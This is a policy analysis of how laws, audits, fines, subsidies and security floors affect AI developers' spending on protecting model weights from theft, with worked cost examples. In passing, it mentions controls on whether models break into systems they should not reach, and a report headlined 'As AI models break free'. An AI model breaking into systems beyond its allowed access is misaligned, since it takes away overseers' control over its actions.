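The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes developers' security somewhat more visible. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its main duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they keep insiders and outsiders from altering or copying "unreleased model weights".

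The law leaves the content of the framework to the developer. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer may not make materially false statements about following its framework, so modest commitments are safer than ambitious ones it fails to meet. It may also redact details to protect trade secrets or its own security, provided it describes what kind of information it removed and why.

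A developer that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have narrowed its ASL-3 standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, but it would have had to publish a justification if the change was material.

The law's biggest gap is in its coverage of theft. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service that copies a model and uses it quietly causes neither, at least at first. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments to the bill narrowed some incident categories to those that cause actual harm. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so customers and investors might not hear even of a theft that had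 to be reported.

SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, although developers rely on many contractors.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach of having large developers write their own frameworks, but requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit that checks whether a company keeps its commitments will detect neglect, but not commitments that were too weak to begin with.

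The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to say which attackers their protections for model weights are meant to stop. The list has to include insiders and outside non-state groups, which is close to RAND's SL3, about the level where the leaked assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic. Signatories also agree to report a serious breach involving the theft of weights to the EU's AI Office within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out, but the underlying AI Act applies to every developer that sells in the EU and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue.

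For a developer with revenue of $40 billion, 3% is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum. If the developer in the example expected such a fine after every theft, it would spend $153 million on security instead of $100 million. The real effect would be smaller because the fine is for breaches of the Act, not for thefts.

### Auditors and assessors

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

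According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord's controls concern how models behave, including whether they break into systems they should not reach. As reported, they do not mention theft of model weights. They could still help against a thief who uses a developer's own AI agents, but a company could pass an audit of every control even if a foreign intelligence service had already copied its weights. The companies also choose their own auditors. Under the Common Criteria, the same arrangement let vendors shop for lenient laboratories.

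Two developers have also given outside assessors access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but they must accept redactions of confidential information and may be asked to delay publication.

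Giving assessors inside access could settle disputes like the one over the leaked ratings, which Anthropic dismissed partly because RAND had made them from outside. But these organisations are best known for studying models, and judging whether a network would withstand a foreign intelligence service takes different skills. Spies could also try to recruit assessors who have an employee's access, so assessors need the same vetting as staff.

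*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would place examiners at AI developers under federal rules, as the government already does at large banks and nuclear plants. It notes that the Pentagon stations staff in weapons contractors' factories while work is under way. Examiners have less reason to be lenient when the company does not choose or pay them.

Independence from the government also matters if customers are to believe a rating. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff of the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This would bring a White House that wants a particular company to succeed or suffer closer to the people who test that company's models.

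A security rating raises a developer's security spending only if someone acts on the rating. In the example, raising spending from $100 million to $900 million costs the developer a net $640 million, so a good rating would have to bring in at least that much extra profit. The Defense Department's 2025 contracts with AI developers were worth at most $200 million each, and most of that was not profit. Government buyers alone would probably not provide enough profit, but banks and hospitals might if they demanded the same rating.

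### Making protection cheaper

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for sharing the cost of security. It draws on interviews with industry and government leaders and other experts, and on a workshop that ranked possible projects. It calls for public investment in security that individual companies "cannot justify commercially". It also recommends that the government share classified intelligence about threats and help vet staff who handle sensitive systems.

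Two of the ten projects that participants ranked as most important would protect model weights directly. One is confidential computing, in which hardware shields data even while a machine is processing it, so the machine's operator can't read it. This would help Anthropic, whose weights are stored on other companies' computers. The other is a tamper-resistant hardware module to hold the weights. Participants ranked a national strategy to deter foreign theft and sabotage above both. Deterrence depends on the consequences attackers face, which no company can increase by itself.

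The paper recommends more security testing and audits for AI developers. Three of its authors would gain from this advice because they work for Irregular, a company that sells both. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. The case for shared research doesn't depend on Irregular's services.

Suppose a hardware design costs $400 million to develop and makes every dollar of protection four times as effective. The developer's chance of theft would halve to 5%, and its combined security spending and expected loss would fall from $300 million to $175 million. No single developer would pay $400 million to save $125 million. Five developers would save $625 million between them, and the expected loss to the world would fall by $2.5 billion for each developer. Governments are a natural source of funding because rivals are reluctant to pay for each other's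 defences.

Subsidizing companies' ordinary security spending is much harder to defend. If the government covered a fixed share of that spending, it would have to cover 96% before the developer chose to spend $900 million. Taxpayers would pay $864 million and the developer $36 million, about a third of what it was spending without help. A contract that paid out only when the developer reached the required level could achieve the same result for $640 million. Either sum is small compared with the $4 billion of expected loss it prevents, but the money would go to one of the richest industries in the world for protecting its own property. A legal duty would provide the same protection at shareholders' expense.

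Government help also tends to bring government control. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Officials could then claim a say in whom the companies hire and when they release their models. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes how government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. A developer that fears such interruptions may avoid working closely with officials, even if they know more than it does about the spies it faces.

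The third objection is secrecy. An executive order in June encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In August, Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House does not plan to publish the framework officials then wrote for these reviews. Outsiders do not know which models it covers, what the thresholds are, or which "trusted partners" get early access, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests may be classified.

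Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result of the White House AI framework a de facto licensing system. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the president to publish the framework. The government has good reasons to hide how it tests for dangerous abilities, since attackers could learn from a published test what to look for. The case for keeping thresholds secret is weaker, because a small developer can't budget for a security level it hasn't been told about, and customers can't reward a company for passing a review whose terms are secret.

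### Fines, audits and subsidies in one model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) compares several of these tools in a model with one language model provider and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Accidents, such as bad legal advice, cost the firms money. The provider can pay for safety training that helps every firm, and each firm can pay for more training of its own. Accidents fall with spending according to a formula that Gordon and Loeb used for breaches.

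Competition generally pushes the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because its negotiated fees don't fully reflect the benefit to the firms. The firms would gain as a group by paying the provider to do more, but their separate bargains don't lead to that payment.

In the model, auditing the provider can leave total safety unchanged because the firms cut their own investment in response. Suppose the firms' target for safety is 100 units and the provider's contribution is the square root of the number of training examples it buys. If it buys 36, it supplies 6 units and each firm adds 94. If an auditor makes it buy 64, it supplies 8 units and each firm adds only 92, so the total is still 100. The audit raises the total only if it requires more than 10,000 examples, at which point the firms have stopped investing.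 Smaller requirements only shift cost from the firms to the provider.

Fines for accidents raise total investment in safety but reduce profits, so firms may adopt AI more slowly. A subsidy raises both investment and profits at the public's expense. Subsidizing the firms raises total safety while they are still investing in it, but once they have stopped, the subsidy has to go to the provider. A very strict rule can make the provider leave the market.

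Tsoy's model concerns safety training rather than the theft of weights. It also excludes catastrophes and assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly. The difference between safety training and weight security matters most for audits. A travel agency can make up for a provider's poor safety training, but it can't guard the provider's weights, so an audit of weight security wouldn't simply shift work from one party to another. Most victims of a theft are also outside the market, where no fee can make the provider bear their losses. The provider is therefore likely to underinvest more in weight security than it does in safety training in the model. Tsoy's main analysis also has only one provider, so no competitor can overtake it while it works on safety.

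### A promise by one and a floor for all

A security floor, or minimum that every developer must meet, lowers the cost of delay for each developer. Suppose the security work takes two months and each month of delay costs a developer $500 million, including $400 million in business that goes to rivals. The delay costs $1 billion if the developer acts alone, but $200 million if a rule delays every developer equally, because no business moves to rivals. Including the net $640 million cost of the protection itself, the total is $1.64 billion for acting alone and $840 million for complying with the floor.

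The floor halves the price of protection without making it profitable, so developers would still have a reason to cheat, and an unenforced rule would soon be no more effective than a promise. A company can also rewrite its own promise when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it needs other people's consent to rewrite a law.

State senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 53, said in a California Senate press release that the law codifies voluntary commitments "to establish a level playing field". It does so only for disclosure, because every large developer must now publish a framework but can choose how much security to plan for. A developer that plans to stop spies still bears a delay that one planning to stop only amateurs avoids. The White House accord comes closer to a common standard because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set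 one. However, it is voluntary and covers six companies, so others remain free to take their customers. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that lawmakers were calling the administration's approach "ad-hoc".

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes minimum safeguards that become stricter as the danger increases. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each one requires, much as the Centers for Disease Control sets biosafety levels for laboratories. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

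Tying a model's release to security gives the developer an immediate reason to act, whereas theft is a distant and uncertain loss. In the example, the developer loses $500 million for every month it is barred from releasing its new model, so it would pay the net $640 million for protection to avoid a wait of more than about 39 days. This is a far stronger incentive than any current fine under California law.

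A rule that applies only at release comes too late to protect the model's weights. A thief can copy a model on the day training ends, and a developer can use it for its own research for months before selling it, or never sell it. The security requirement therefore has to apply before training starts, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Regulators could use the amount of training computation as a rough guide to capability, as SB 53 does with its threshold of 10^26 operations. They would also need to announce the requirement well in advance, because buildings and chips take years to replace.

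### Rivals outside the rule

Opponents of a minimum security standard for American developers usually point to foreign competitors. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes an American developer's finding that a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools. Its ability was comparable to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

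These findings weaken the case for protection in one respect and strengthen it in another. If a free model matches a guarded one after five months, stealing the guarded one adds to the danger only for those five months. But the committees also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities that its companies extracted from American models. American developers are therefore already losing, through poor protection, part of the lead that a security floor might put at risk.

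Suppose that an American developer is six months ahead of its foreign rivals, that a theft would wipe out the lead, and that the chance of theft is 10% without extra protection. Its expected lead is 5.4 months. If protection takes two months and cuts the chance to 2%, the expected lead falls to 3.9 months, so on this measure the developer should not slow down. Protection would increase the expected lead only if the chance of theft without it exceeded about 35%, or 18% if the work took one month. Anthropic has said that no frontier developer could stop a government that combined several unknown flaws, so the chance may well be that high if such a government is trying. People who disagree about a minimum security standard may be disagreeing about the chance of theft.

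A minimum standard for weight security would not stop distillation, which copies a model by training another on its answers. The committees therefore also recommend sharing information about threats and penalizing companies that extract abilities illicitly. Other countries cannot join such a standard in the ordinary way if their leading developers publish their weights, because a rule against theft does not constrain a company that gives its model away.
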